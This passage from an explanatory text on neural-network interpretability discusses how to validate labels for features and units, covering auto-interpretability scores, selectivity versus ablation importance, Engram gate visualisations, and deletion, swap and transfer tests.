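Suppose a feature is described as "cats", and it activates on nine of ten prompts about cats but also on six of ten prompts about dogs. Then A is 0.9, B is 0.4 and S is only 0.55. "Pets" might be a better description. Their method scored 91.4 per cent on average, compared with 78.3 per cent for an earlier one, so descriptions of what activates a feature can be quite accurate.

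Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that language models usually both write and grade these descriptions and may share the same biases, so even a good score can be unreliable. Their system compares several descriptions and scores for each feature and has people check selected cases. It also looks for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two that each respond to some mathematical terms. Good scores can miss this problem because each feature looks sensible until the two are compared.

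Another problem is that one description can fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that an accurate description may therefore fail to distinguish a feature from others. It also cites a finding that features from untrained networks with random weights get interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained networks. As with the random directions in BERT, an experimenter needs to know how well a meaningless feature would score on the same test.

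In some newer methods, one network describes a model's internal state in a sentence, and a second network checks the sentence by reconstructing the state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a false sentence can still allow an accurate reconstruction. For example, if both networks always used "the text is about Berlin" for states that concern Paris, the second network could still recover the state. Changing the state and observing the model's response would test directly whether the state concerns Paris or Berlin.

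### Selective units and important units

If an item responds to only one kind of input, we might expect it to be important for that input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more to image classifiers, networks that assign each image to one of several classes. They measured a unit's selectivity as

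$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the others. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8.

They then ablated the units one at a time. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network that sorted photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

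Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the overall score hides what selective units do. In a network that recognised 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. These two losses together lower the average by

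$$\frac{23+15}{365}\approx 0.1 \text{ points}$$

Removing a unit that serves only a few classes can't change the average much, so the two sets of results are compatible. The largest loss among 365 classes will always look somewhat large, but Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer and found smaller losses for individual classes.

It may still be hard to guess from a unit's theme which class its removal will harm most. Removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mainly harmed the recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Presumably all three often have lettering on them, but few people would have thought to test pop bottles based on the label "trade signs".

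*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units. In an experiment described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that the networks did not need selective units, and that learning them sometimes impaired performance. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning early in training, so a test on the finished network can miss a role that a unit had earlier.

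A unit can also be important while hardly responding. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 36 units to continue an irregular series of numbers. They removed many different combinations of units to calculate a Shapley value for each unit at every moment. Unit 32 made a large contribution to the output, even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, which is very low compared with the other units.

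This happens because later parts of a network can magnify or shrink a signal. A unit with an activity of 0.005 and an outgoing weight of 400 adds 2 to the output, while one with an activity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.08. In the actual network, the units also influence each other, which further distorts the relation between a unit's activity and its effect on the output. The evidence comes mostly from one small network, but the same arithmetic applies to any lookup in which a weak match can select a very large value.

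### The pictures of Engram's gates

Cheng and colleagues recently inferred the role of Engram, a lookup table inside a language model, from the text where the model uses it. They coloured sample texts according to how far Engram's gate opened at each token. The gate opened widely at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", set phrases such as "By the way", and Chinese idioms and historical names. They conclude that Engram identifies fixed patterns, so the rest of the network does not have to memorise them.

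According to a footnote, the model computes eight gates for every token, four in each of two layers, and not all of them show an interpretable pattern. The pictures show only the gates that corresponded most closely to meaningful phrases. Choosing from eight makes it easier to find a pattern. If each gate independently had a 20 per cent chance of looking meaningful by accident, at least one would look meaningful with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent. The patterns in the pictures are probably not accidents, since similar ones appear in English and Chinese, but we can't tell from them what the other gates respond to.

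There is better evidence that the gates are useful. When the researchers trained smaller models without some of Engram's components, leaving out the gate was one of the three changes that harmed prediction most. This supports the design as a whole but not any particular interpretation of a single gate.

Even a complete set of pictures would show only how well keys match their context. The model rescales the key but not the value, so doubling an entry's stored numbers would double the value and leave the gate unchanged. A brighter colour therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger contribution.

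The pictures also don't show what the value contains. The entry for "Alexander the Great" might hold facts about Alexander, or it might only mark the three words as a single name. Switching off the whole table, as Cheng's group did, can't settle this because it affects every phrase at once. An experimenter could instead keep the gate for this phrase and replace its value with the one for "Catherine the Great". If the model then answered questions about Alexander with facts about Catherine, the value would evidently determine which person the model links to the phrase. The facts themselves might still be in later layers, so a further test would have to disable those.

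### Labels from ablation have limits too

"The currency note" describes what the note about Paris hotels does more accurately, but this label depends on the questions in the test. If none of the 100 questions had been about payment, deleting the note would have changed nothing. Even with the four payment questions included, deleting it might have had no effect if the assistant could also find the accepted currencies on the hotels' websites. The label "*Donkey Kong* transistors" in Jonas and Kording's experiment likewise depended on the choice of games.

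*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) sorts the units of an image classifier in a similar way. Some units were important for most classes, some for a few, and some for none. A unit in the last group might have a backup, or it might be important for images that weren't in the test.

The right task also depends on where a part is in the network. Huang's group notes that if two neurons are both described as "numerical values", one in an early layer may detect a number while one in a later layer compares two numbers. A task that requires only detection would make the later neuron look irrelevant.

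Training also affects how precisely a unit can be labeled by the class that suffers most when it is removed. When Zhou's group trained a classifier with dropout, which randomly switches off units, in one layer, removing a single unit from that layer did much less harm to any one class. Such labels would therefore be vaguer than in the version trained without dropout, although both do the same task.

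### Why usage is a good place to start

None of this makes usage-based labels useless. In a learned table, the queries that reach an entry during training also shape its value. In the simplest form of training, the value changes by

$$\Delta v=-\eta\sum_q a(q)\,g(q)$$

where η is the step size, a(q) is the strength of the match, and g(q) indicates how the output for that query should change to reduce the network's error. Queries that never reach the entry have a(q) = 0 and contribute nothing. The value therefore reflects what the matching queries needed, and we should expect some connection between the two.

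But g(q) depends on what the network was still getting wrong. If the rest of the network already handled most questions about Paris hotels and failed only on payment, training would make the value mainly about payment, even though very few of the queries were about it. Also, the connection holds for the training queries, which may differ from those a researcher later collects.

Zhou's group fitted a simple model to the units of three trained networks to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would suffer most if the unit were removed. On two other networks, the prediction was right 38 per cent of the time. This is far better than the roughly 0.3 per cent expected from guessing evenly among 365 classes, but it still means the prediction was wrong for most units.

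If usage suggests one likely task for each item, the experimenter can save a great deal of work by starting with one deletion test per item and adding other tasks only for the items that turn out to matter.

### Testing a proposed label

It helps to decide what a label means before testing it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes a feature that predicts whether a text is positive or negative, one that an experimenter can use to make the output more positive, and one that the model itself uses to determine sentiment. "Sentiment feature" could mean any of these, and evidence that a feature fits one meaning is not evidence that it fits the others.

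For the note about Paris hotels, two possible labels lead to these predictions:

| Test | "General advice on Paris hotels" | "Currencies at Paris hotels" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask new questions about Paris hotels | The assistant retrieves the note | The assistant retrieves the note |
| Ask about Paris museums or Lyon hotels | It doesn't | It doesn't |
| Delete the note | Many kinds of answer get worse | Only answers about payment get worse |
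| Change "US dollars" to "Swiss francs" | No clear prediction | Answers about payment now mention francs |
| Give the note to another assistant | It helps with many hotel questions | It helps with questions about payment |

The first two tests take little effort and can rule out a bad description of the key, but they can't show which of these labels is right. New queries should come from a different source than the ones that suggested the label, since a second sample of Quora questions would have confirmed that neuron 221 was about songs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, and has two language models test each other's descriptions.

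Near misses should be hard enough to expose a label that is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar output direction is active. A label that is too narrow needs a different check. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that such a label can still score well when an evaluator writes new examples from it, because all the examples activate the feature. It scores badly only when the evaluator has to recognise known activating examples.

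Deletion tests should include tasks that would be unaffected if the item's label is right, as well as tasks that would suffer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the target score by the average change in the other scores. If deleting an item lowers the target score by 0.6 and changes the others by 0.05 on average, the ratio is 12. A ratio near 1 would suggest general damage. The ratio can be high by chance when the other changes are very small, so the experimenter should report both the drop and the average change.

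Swapping a note's value is a more demanding test than deleting the note, because the label has to predict the new answer. Deletion could change answers about payment by making the assistant less confident, but it wouldn't make the assistant mention Swiss francs. If the assistant mentions them after the value is changed to Swiss francs, the value must have influenced what it said about currency. The swap works best with a false value that the assistant couldn't get from anywhere else, and the tester has to make sure the key stays the same.

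Moving an item to another system tests whether its label describes the item itself or only its role in the first system. A text note is easy to move, but a failure is hard to interpret because the second assistant may already have the payment information or may read the note differently. An experimenter can't simply move an entry from a learned table, because its numbers have an effect only through the layers that learned to process them, but can look for a similar entry in the second network and repeat the deletion and the swap there. Zhou's group did much the same when it tested its predictions on networks it had not used to make them.
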